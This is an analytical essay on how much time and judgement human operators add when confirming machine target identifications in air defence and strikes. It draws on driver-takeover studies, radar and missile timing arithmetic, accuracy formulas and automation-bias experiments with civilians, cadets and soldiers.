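Most measurements of how long people need come from self-driving cars. When a car driving itself on a motorway meets something it can't handle, it sounds a warning and the driver, who may have been reading, has to take over. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls this a close civilian analogue, given how little research there is on weapon operators. ARI states that people cannot build even minimal situation awareness in less than roughly three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving up to about seven. It uses these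 figures to support a proposed five-second minimum between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement, but names no study for either.

The experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter is the nearest match. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat, lasting between one and 20 seconds, with four or six other cars on the road. After each clip, the viewers placed the cars on a map and marked each as faster than, slower than or level with their own. The number of cars they placed was about as accurate after seven seconds as after 20. The positions they gave the cars stopped improving measurably at 12 seconds. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, probably because people have to find the cars before they can watch how they move.

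So seven seconds is a fair estimate of how long people need to know roughly how many cars are around. They need longer to know where all the cars are, and much longer to know what the cars are doing, which is closer to what an air-defence crew needs. Even the seven-second estimate is less certain than it seems, because people's counts were barely better after seven seconds than after three.

The evidence for the three-second figure is weaker. Before the main experiment, seven people watched similar clips and pressed the space bar when they had seen enough to feel safe taking over. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and the shortest time recorded was three. In the main experiment, people also stopped getting better at placing cars in the correct lane after three seconds of viewing. Neither result shows that awareness appears suddenly at about three seconds. People's sense of whether they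 had enough time was also a poor guide to their performance, since those who felt rushed did not do significantly worse than the others.

The seven-second figure also comes from *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), by Gold, Damböck and colleagues. Drivers in a BMW simulator, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour and busy with a visual task, got a warning either five or seven seconds before reaching a crash in their lane. The five-second group first braked sooner, after 2.1 seconds on average compared with 3.1 for the seven-second group, but they responded worse, and three of them stopped dead or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily.

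The seven-second group did not do well either. Their manoeuvres were about three times as violent, measured by acceleration, as those of people who had been driving the whole time and came upon the same crash. Only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lane. Seven seconds was the longer of the two warnings that Gold and colleagues tested, and their results give reason to doubt that it is enough.

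Other experiments suggest that people need longer. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) compared warnings of four, six, eight and 12 seconds. Drivers needed at least eight seconds to spot a hidden hazard as reliably as people who had never handed over control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which reactions were fastest with a three-second warning but safest with seven, and another in which awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds.

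The first movement comes much earlier than any of these. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and reported that drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to make their first deliberate steering or braking input. Averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within a study, a minority of drivers usually take far longer than the rest, so a time limit based on the average would be too short for many drivers. Researchers' recommended warning times range from five to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues also found that very long warning times do harm, because drivers may mistake the warnings for false alarms.

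But people may not need the full picture to act correctly. In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) repeated the clip experiment with a stationary car in the lane ahead and asked viewers whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or do nothing. How well viewers could reconstruct the scene was only weakly to moderately related to whether they chose correctly. A driver who knows the left lane is free doesn't need to know how many cars are behind. Similarly, an operator who notices one valid friendly IFF reply has good reason to hold fire without knowing what else is in the sky.

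### How far the comparison with drivers holds

The driver in these experiments has been looking at a tablet for some minutes and starts with no awareness of the situation. An operator on watch is usually looking at the display already and may have followed the aircraft for a while, which should make the operator faster. The operator has also trained for the task, whereas the participants in the clip experiments were mostly people in their twenties, many of them students.

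In other ways the operator has the harder job. The operator often has only symbols to look at, while a driver can see the road. There were at most six cars to place, but a busy air picture can hold dozens of tracks. A driver who is unsure can brake, which is nearly always safer than carrying on. An operator has no safe default, because firing may kill a friendly crew and holding fire may lose the ship.

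The driver studies are therefore decent evidence that people need several seconds, and often more than ten, to take in a changing scene they had not been following. They can't support a precise threshold for weapons. Only tests with trained crews on a particular console could show whether the minimum for that console should be, say, three seconds or 15.

### How long a missile leaves

The time available for a decision depends first on how far away the radar can detect a target. The Earth's curve hides low objects at a distance. A radar first detects a target at a distance in kilometres of approximately 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), the usual estimate, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. The factor 4.12 accounts for the atmosphere bending radar waves slightly downwards. A ship's radar 15 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from 4.12 × (3.87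 + 2.24), or about 25 kilometres.

Say the crew wants to hit the missile at least 10 kilometres away, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second. The window is the time the missile takes to fly the 15 kilometres from the horizon to the interception point, minus the time the interceptor takes to get there:

window = 15,000 / missile speed − 10,000 / 900

The interceptor needs 11 seconds after launch. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, takes 50 seconds to cover the 15 kilometres, which leaves about 40 seconds for everything before launch. A missile flying at 900 metres a second takes 17 seconds, which leaves about 6 seconds.

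The operator doesn't get all of that time. If the radar turns once every two seconds and needs three looks to form a track, the third look comes four seconds after the first. Against the slower missile, the crew still has about 35 seconds, enough for one person to get through Endsley's three levels for a single target. If four such missiles arrive together and one person handles them in turn, each gets about nine seconds. Against the faster missile, less than two seconds remain. A person can press a button in that time, but the driver studies give no reason to think they could also check whether the label is right. Removing the human check would give the crew several more seconds, which is the practical case for letting the system fire by itself.

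Crews can also gain time in other ways. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Window, 300 m/s missile | Window, 900 m/s missile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Interceptor averages 1,800 m/s | 44 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Radar 30 metres high | 62 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Interception at 5 kilometres | 61 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |

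Letting the missile come closer is risky, because a miss at 5 kilometres leaves little time for a second shot. The figures for the airborne radar assume that it can pick out a small missile against the sea from 235 kilometres, which is optimistic, and that it can pass the track to the ship. Still, the six-second window results partly from what the navy bought and where it put its sensors. It also applies only to low, fast targets. An airliner cruising at 10,000 metres would come over the same ship's horizon more than 400 kilometres away, and at 250 metres a second would take nearly half an hour to arrive.

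### When physics sets the deadline and when people do

Some weapons arrive too fast for a person to approve the defence, whatever equipment the defender buys. A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 300 metres a second from 100 metres away arrives in a third of a second. Even the fastest button presses in the animal experiments took most of that time, and the defence still has to hit the grenade. Vehicle defences such as Trophy and Iron Fist therefore respond automatically, within milliseconds according to ARI, and the systems that shoot down artillery and mortar shells fire within seconds of radar detection. ARI would exempt both kinds of system from its proposed minimum because physics determines how long they have to respond.

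People still make decisions about these systems, but they do so earlier, when they switch the system on and choose what counts as a threat. Deciding in advance is easier to accept for incoming shells than for aircraft, because a shell can largely be identified by its speed, size and path, and there is nobody on board. The remaining danger is mostly to soldiers or civilians near the interception, and an operator with a third of a second to act could not protect them.

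A short deadline can also come from poor design. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars that warned the driver only about half a second before drifting out of their lane. That was too little time for any driver to do much, although the driver was formally responsible for taking over.

When the target is a mobile launcher, the enemy sets the deadline but leaves minutes to act. See and colleagues note that a Scud crew could drive off within three to five minutes of firing. Examining one radar image for 8.4 seconds takes up at most 5 per cent of that time. But each image covered a square about 600 metres across, so searching an area of 10 by 10 kilometres would require nearly 270 of them. At the speeds measured in the experiment, one person would take 14 minutes to examine them all on open ground and 37 in clutter. A real search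 would probably take longer, because every image in the experiment contained a launcher and people did not have to decide that one was empty. Software that quickly cut the 270 images to five would give the analyst more than half a minute to judge each one before the crew could drive off, at least if the radar could collect the images in time.

Bridges, depots and headquarters buildings do not move, so if planners have known a target's position for weeks, another ten minutes of checking seldom changes whether the strike can succeed. Any hurry comes mainly from how many targets the commander wants to hit and how many people are available to check them. Checking 1,000 targets for five minutes each takes 83 hours of work, or about ten people for an eight-hour shift. Allowing 20 seconds per target cuts the work to under six hours, which one person could do in a single shift.

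Commanders can still have good reasons to hurry. Striking many sites at once may stop the enemy from moving aircraft or hiding equipment after the first explosions, and ARI accepts that long delays could give an advantage to an opponent that doesn't wait. Striking a fixed building can also become urgent when a particular person walks in or a convoy starts loading outside. Those deadlines usually allow minutes or hours, whereas the crew facing the 900-metre-a-second missile has less than two seconds.

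## How much a human check can add to a machine's judgement

Giving a crew time to check the machine's label will not necessarily make the label more accurate, because people catch some of the machine's mistakes but also overturn some correct labels. The calculations below compare these two effects, using numbers invented for illustration except where a source is named.

### When overrides help

Take a choice between two labels, hostile and not hostile, so that rejecting one means choosing the other. Let a be the machine's accuracy, h the chance that the person overrides the machine when it is wrong, and f the chance that the person overrides it when it is right. The final label is correct if the machine is right and the person leaves it alone, or if the machine is wrong and the person steps in:

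joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The check gains (1 − a)h and loses af, so it raises accuracy only if f/h is below (1 − a)/a.

Suppose the machine labels 950 of 1,000 tracks correctly, and a person checking the labels overrides 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 2 per cent of the correct ones. The person corrects 15 labels but makes 19 correct ones wrong, so accuracy falls from 95 to 94.6 per cent. If the person overrides only 1 per cent of the correct labels, accuracy rises to about 95.6 per cent.

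The person who made things worse was still 15 times as likely to override a wrong label as a right one. But right labels outnumbered wrong ones by 19 to one, so they overrode more right labels than wrong ones. Improving on the machine's labels gets harder as the machine gets more accurate. If it is 99 per cent accurate, someone who catches 30 per cent of its errors can overturn at most three in every 1,000 correct labels without making the results less accurate.

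Telling the crew to be more suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because suspicion tends to raise both h and f. If it raised them to 50 and 5 per cent, accuracy would fall to about 92.8 per cent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. It lists poor displays and too little viewing time among the things that make cues hard to detect. Better displays and more time could raise h without raising f.

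Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a closely related result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*. If the machine is more accurate than the person, and any answer they agree on becomes the final answer, the pair is more accurate than either alone only when overrides of the machine are right more often than wrong. They also give counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In the table, "corrected" means the AI was wrong and the final decision was right, and "spoiled" means the reverse.

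| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 80% | 76% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces | 70% | 59% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 83% | 73% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 81% | 78% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
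| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 77% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

In the four studies where the AI alone beat the clinicians alone, clinicians using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. In the other three, the combination beat both. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, found much the same pattern when they pooled 74 studies. On average, combinations did better than either people or AI alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

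Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from intervening. Their counts only partly support that explanation. The clinicians reading knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors, compared with 42 per cent in the colorectal study, where the combination succeeded. But they also changed a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with about 5 per cent there. So unnecessary overrides seem to explain much of the poor result. These clinicians had also formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which an operator in a confirmation step usually hasn't done.

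### When hostile aircraft are rare

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far a crew can trust a "hostile" label. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 tracks are hostile and a classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of both hostile and non-hostile tracks. It flags 95 of the 100 hostile tracks and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 95 of its 590 "hostile" labels, or about 16 per cent, are correct. A classifier that labelled every track "not hostile" would be 99 per cent accurate but would miss every hostile track.

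*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how well a flag must separate true cases from false ones. The paper is about software that predicts violent crime by defendants awaiting trial, but the mathematics applies to any yes-or-no judgement, including a human one. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a flag on a true case divided by the chance of a flag on a false one, here 0.95/0.05, or 19. If 1 per cent of cases are true, the ratio has to reach 99 before even half the flags are right. Recalibrating the scores might replace a displayed 0.95 with a more accurate 0.16, but it can't raise the ratio from 19 to 99.

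The same rule applies to overrides, because a person who overrides a label is flagging a rare event, a machine error. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, the person must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong label as a right one for the overrides to correct more errors than they introduce.

Real ratios can be far lower than one in 100. During 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body. The imaginary classifier would have flagged eight or nine of the missiles and about 2,050 friendly flights. Patriot's real error rate was much lower, but the board noted that the 60 deployed Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even very improbable failures could lead to friendly fire.

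The rarity of hostile objects strengthens the case for checking "hostile" labels. Among the 590 in the example, wrong labels outnumber right ones by 5.2 to one, so even rejecting labels at random would raise accuracy. The 9,410 "not hostile" labels include only five errors. To raise accuracy there, a person would have to be nearly 1,900 times as likely to override an error as a correct label. A crew's time is therefore much better spent checking the "hostile" labels, as they do in a confirmation step.

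Suppose the operator rejects 80 per cent of the false "hostile" labels and 10 per cent of the correct ones. The operator then approves about 99 false labels and 86 correct ones. The share that is correct rises from 16 to 46 per cent, but more than half of the approved targets still aren't hostile.

### Unequal costs

The joint-accuracy formula weights every mistake equally, but a crew has good reason not to. The operator in the last example prevents 396 wrongful engagements but lets nine or ten more attackers through. That is worthwhile unless missing an attacker is more than about 42 times as bad as shooting at something that isn't hostile, which defenders of an aircraft carrier might think it is.

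A human check that lowers accuracy can also be worth keeping if the errors it corrects would do more harm than the errors it introduces. If each of the 15 labels that the person corrected in the first example would have led to an attack on an airliner, and the 19 that the person made wrong only let cheap reconnaissance drones pass, hardly anyone would want to remove the person.

Campagner and colleagues compare two simple ways of combining judgements, one requiring both parties to say yes and the other accepting a yes from either. They find that requiring agreement may work better when true cases are rare, and that accepting a yes from either may work better when they are common. A confirmation step requires agreement, so it can stop a wrongful engagement but can't add a target the machine missed.

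Suppose the person is also right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of track, and that person and machine err independently. If both must say "hostile", they engage about 90 hostile tracks and 25 others, so 78 per cent of their targets are hostile. If either verdict is enough, they engage nearly all 100 hostile tracks but also 965 others. Requiring agreement greatly reduces mistaken engagements in this example, but that result depends heavily on the errors being independent.

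### When person and machine make the same mistakes

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals*, give the standard formula for the chance that both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = eₚeₘ + ρ√(eₚ(1 − eₚ)eₘ(1 − eₘ))

Here eₚ and eₘ are the error rates of the person and the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The errors are unrelated when ρ is 0, and the two always fail together when ρ is 1 and their error rates are equal. If each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, unrelated errors coincide on 0.25 per cent of tracks. With a correlation of 0.41, they coincide on 2.2 per cent. The pair would then engage about 218 tracks that aren't hostile, instead of 25, and only 30 per cent of the tracks they engaged would be hostile.

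The 0.41 comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which compared the answers of human committees and AI models on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans. The exact figure will probably differ in air defence. It is more useful to compare it with the correlation between the errors of two AI models, which was 0.60. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) likewise found that classifiers' answers matched other classifiers' answers more than they matched people's. A person therefore probably provides a better second opinion than another classifier, at least if the person can look at the evidence.

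Much of that advantage can disappear if the person sees the machine's suggestion first. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, human committees correctly answered 37 per cent of the questions that one model got wrong, but only 21 per cent when they could see that model's candidate answers.

A person and a machine also tend to make the same errors when the data they share is faulty. If a radar has merged the echoes of a friendly and an enemy aircraft, the software and the operator both start from a bad track, and the operator can't separate the two aircraft by studying the screen for longer.

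Shared data can also make a crew too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models correlation neglect, in which people treat a machine's advice as independent of what they already know, although both rest on the same evidence. Suppose the classifier has labelled a track hostile because of its speed and height, so the chance that it is hostile is 16 per cent. The operator then notices the speed and height and counts them as fresh evidence of equal strength. The operator's estimate of the odds rises from 19:99 to 361:99, a 78 per cent chance, although the true chance is still 16 per cent.

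In this model, when the person and the machine rely on enough of the same information, giving the person the machine's advice is never best, and one of them should decide alone. At the other extreme, Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that people can guarantee themselves a gain if their errors are negatively correlated with the machine's, meaning they tend to be right where it is wrong. An air-defence crew could move towards this by checking something the classifier did not use, such as a second sensor or a list of friendly flights.

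Even when a person and a machine make different mistakes, someone has to be able to tell which of them is right. In the study by Shi and colleagues, human committees were right and the AI wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, so always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78 per cent. But across 260 combinations of data set, confidence signal and human–AI pairing, even the best rule for choosing did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a gain of only 0.4 percentage points, partly because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

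*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. People handled only the cases where the AI had low confidence, and the software gave them evidence without a verdict. Accuracy reached 91.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone.

### Targets the machine never puts forward

An operator who sees only the tracks labelled "hostile" cannot correct the five hostile tracks that the classifier missed. The formula describes the whole system only if the person reviews every label. Someone who confirms recommendations reviews a selection that other people's choices have already shaped.

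Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the human choices in target verification into stages. Before the software classifies anyone or anything, people decide which class of persons or objects they may lawfully attack, how to sort potential targets into that class and which features to use. Wolf argues that precautions against false positives belong at every stage, since the operator's check at the end is only one safeguard.

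Choosing a stricter threshold for the classifier can raise the share of correct flags almost as much as adding a human check. Suppose a stricter setting flags 80 per cent of hostile tracks and only 1 per cent of the others. It would produce 80 correct flags and 99 false ones, so 45 per cent would be correct before anyone checked them, compared with the 46 per cent that the operator achieved at the looser setting. However, the stricter setting would miss 20 attackers, while the looser setting with the operator's check misses 14 or 15.

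### Accuracy and authority

Someone who approves every label has an h and an f of zero, so joint accuracy is a. The outcomes are the same as if they weren't there, even if they have full authority to refuse. Someone who overrides one label in ten at random does influence who gets shot at, but lowers accuracy from 95 to 86 per cent. Neither a person's ability to change the outcome nor high joint accuracy is therefore evidence that the person contributes to that accuracy.

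American bail hearings show that the power to overrule a machine can make decisions worse. Judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance, while the other 10 per cent beat it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, suggests that the successful judges may be better at picking out what matters from information the algorithm does not use, though the evidence comes from only 62 judges.

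*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from studies like these that people are usually wrong about when to depart from an algorithm, and that giving them discretion therefore doesn't protect anyone. But De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff screening calls to a child-abuse hotline followed a risk tool less often when it displayed a wrong score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. So people can sometimes tell when a machine is wrong, but whether they can tell reliably enough depends on how accurate the machine is and how much harm each mistake does.

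Having authority over a decision may also affect how hard people look. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, presents an economic model in which an employer who wants a worker to investigate the options is more likely to let the worker decide, even though the AI's choices match the employer's interests more closely. By the same logic, an operator whose refusals have no effect has little reason to study the track, so h will probably fall.

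An overseer needs knowledge as well as authority and effort. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. A reject button gives the overseer the power to change the outcome but doesn't meet the other three requirements.

Some of the knowledge has to come from experience of when the machine fails. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten had told participants the right answers as they went along. People and AI together tended to do better in those ten, although the evidence is tentative and no study had directly compared feedback with no feedback. Air-defence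 crews can get such feedback in a simulator, but in war it often comes late or not at all.

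## Experiments on people who confirm or reject machine identifications

Experiments are needed to measure how often people catch a machine's wrong labels and how often they overturn its correct ones. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an unusually large experiment on aircraft recognition. It involved 9,000 adults in 2022, with 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan.

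### Sorting aircraft with advice

Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They could judge by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice pictures with no time limit, they did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to give a first answer in each and some features partly or completely hidden. They then received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. In some rounds they received no advice, and their first answer stood. The adviser supposedly either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing".

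However it was described, the advice was random and right only half the time. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts the first answer about half the time, and few people change an answer that the advice supports. Participants therefore probably switched to the advised answer in a little under half of the disagreements.

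Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, experience and general familiarity. After AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate what they know. In their view, novices are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

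The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, but not whether anyone relied on it too much, because it counts switches to right and wrong answers alike. Its upper end is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Another result is better evidence that background helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as background increased.

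A bigger problem is that most participants could barely do the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser who might know better. Participants who got all five right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Trained operators would presumably be more like those who got all five right.

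### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

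| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Modelled chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The modelled rates are about twice the raw ones because they exclude rounds with correct advice, in which the AI could not mislead anyone. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. The real gap may be wider, because wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right. Civilians probably had fewer right first answers, since they scored 52 per cent in practice and cadets scored 77 per cent.

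Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The gap remained when they controlled for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI, but background in AI had no detectable effect of its own in that analysis. This counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The civilians also came from nine countries and answered three years earlier. The cadets had volunteered for a little course credit, and may have tried harder.

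The figures for algorithm aversion, which would mean that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, are much harder to accept. The totals seem to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions in the experiment involved AI advice, which should give about 524 rounds for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. The reported totals are very close, at 516 and 1,592. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms. Only about half the advice was correct, so 45 per cent is close to the highest score possible.

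A rough correction is possible for the cadets. About 258 of their rounds had correct advice. If their first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were during practice, they already agreed with that advice in about 199 rounds. That leaves about 59 disagreements, of which about 30 were real rejections. Cadets would then have rejected correct advice in about 6 per cent of all rounds, or somewhat more if the time limit made their first answers worse. Keeping their first answer in half of those disagreements isn't obviously a bias either, if they were usually right and knew little about the adviser.

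On the same assumption, cadets' final answers were right in about 69 per cent of rounds with wrong advice and wrong in about 12 per cent of rounds with correct advice. By the joint-accuracy formula, people with those rates would improve on a machine only if it was right less than about 86 per cent of the time. They might defer more to a machine they knew to be more accurate than that, so the figure is only a rough guide.

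Neither experiment put the confirmation itself under time pressure. The limit of 7 or 10 seconds applied to the first answer, and the researchers mention none for the revision. Their example of the revision screen shows the advice, the earlier answer and two buttons, but no timer or picture of the aircraft. Participants had also given their own answer before they saw the advice. Operators who confirm machine identifications usually haven't, so they may well accept wrong labels more often than the cadets did.

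### Random advice about a remembered target

People deferred to the machine more often when they had only their memory to rely on. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online play a drone operator. Participants saw eight greyscale pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, which agreed or disagreed with theirs at random. They could then change their answer, and finally chose whether to fire a missile. They could take as long as they liked.

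When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their first answers had been right 72 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 65 per cent online, but after a disagreement only 54 and 41 per cent of their final answers were right. The robot's manner made little difference. People reversed their answer 68 per cent of the time for an animated humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65 per cent for a machine that displayed its answer in a text box. A plain label on a targeting screen could probably sway people almost as much as a humanoid robot.

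Whether these people trusted the robot too much depends on what they could have known. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Anyone who believes the robot is better ought to switch to its answer. Holbrook and colleagues reply that the robot had introduced itself as fallible, and that its frequent disagreement might have made people suspicious. But the disagreement was a weak clue. A perfect robot would have disagreed with someone who was right 72 per cent of the time in three or four of the 12 rounds, and this one disagreed in about six. Nobody learned the right answers during the task. The experiment is better evidence that people assume an unfamiliar machine is competent than that they ignore signs that it isn't.

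The participants exercised some judgement. They were less likely to reverse a correct answer than a wrong one, and less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Those who kept their answers had initially been more confident, at about 66 per cent compared with 49 per cent for those who changed them.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see an AI's recommendation. That may help, but their participants had already given an answer and a confidence rating before the robot responded, and most still deferred to it. Thinking first is probably more useful when the operator has something to examine, such as an infrared picture.

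Soldiers may be more sceptical of a machine's advice when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, and none described following the robot blindly. But participants were describing their own reasoning, and people who say they distrust a machine may still follow it when they are unsure what they saw.

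### Cues that miss targets or raise false alarms

Some target-recognition software only points to a possible target and leaves the rest to the operator. In a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008), 24 students each acted as a gunner in a simulated vehicle while also running a ground robot and answering a spoken question every 33 seconds. Icons on the screen and a vibrating belt signalled the direction of hostile soldiers. Each run contained ten hostile soldiers and ten civilians. The gunners also had to report the civilians, for whom the software gave no cues.

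Half the students had an aid that cued all ten hostile soldiers but also raised eight false alarms. The other half had an aid that raised no false alarms but missed eight of the ten. Chen and Terrence rated both as 60 per cent reliable. The table averages the results over three versions of the robot task.

| Aid | Hostile soldiers found | Civilians spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Eight false alarms, no misses | 66% | 36% |
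| No false alarms, eight misses | 55% | 49% |

The first group missed a third of the hostile soldiers although the aid had pointed to all of them. The second group's aid pointed to only two in ten of the hostile soldiers, but the group found more than half, so they must have done most of the searching themselves. That searching probably also explains why they spotted more civilians. With 12 people in each group, these averages are uncertain, and the effect varied from person to person. People who considered themselves good at controlling their attention did better with the aid that missed targets, and the others did better with the one that raised false alarms.

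Civilians remain in danger even when cues are fully reliable. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, such cues helped gunners find more hostile targets, but the gunners spotted fewer of the civilians, a decline that a test counting only the enemies found would have missed.

Chen and Terrence distinguish compliance, which means acting when an aid gives an alert, from reliance, which means relaxing when it doesn't. People often lump the two together as trust. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested 68 people who used a collision warning aid while monitoring drones. People complied more with an aid prone to misses and relied more on an aid prone to false alarms. Both responses are sensible, because an operator has good reason to act on alerts from an aid that seldom raises false alarms, and to relax when an aid that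 seldom misses anything is silent. Yet people's ratings of their trust fell by similar amounts for both kinds of error, so asking a crew how far they trust a system won't reveal which mistakes they are likely to make.

The threshold for a "hostile" label therefore affects the crew as well as the classifier. If it is low, operators who keep seeing false labels may start to dismiss true ones. Chen and Terrence cite a review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that people do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability falls below about 70 per cent. That figure comes from other tasks, so it serves more as a warning than as a standard for weapons.

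*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) tested whether highlighting a person helps soldiers identify them. Forty US soldiers in virtual-reality headsets guarded a checkpoint as a figure in uniform walked towards them. They had to shoot the figure if its camouflage was closer to an enemy pattern and let it pass if it was closer to a friendly one. In some blocks of trials, a yellow box or a soft glow marked the figure and about a third of the civilians nearby, but neither marking indicated friend or foe.

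The markings made little difference to errors, which rose as the camouflage became less clear. Soldiers were wrong 7 per cent of the time when the camouflage was clear, 12 per cent when it was a 65:35 blend of the two patterns and 50 per cent when the blend was nearly even. They misjudged 31 per cent of friendly figures but only 15 per cent of enemies, so they erred towards shooting. With the box, they let the figure come slightly closer before deciding, to 25 metres compared with nearly 28 without any marking. The soldiers could already see the figure, and the software gave them no new evidence about whose side it was on.

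### What people hear about a machine and what they learn from it

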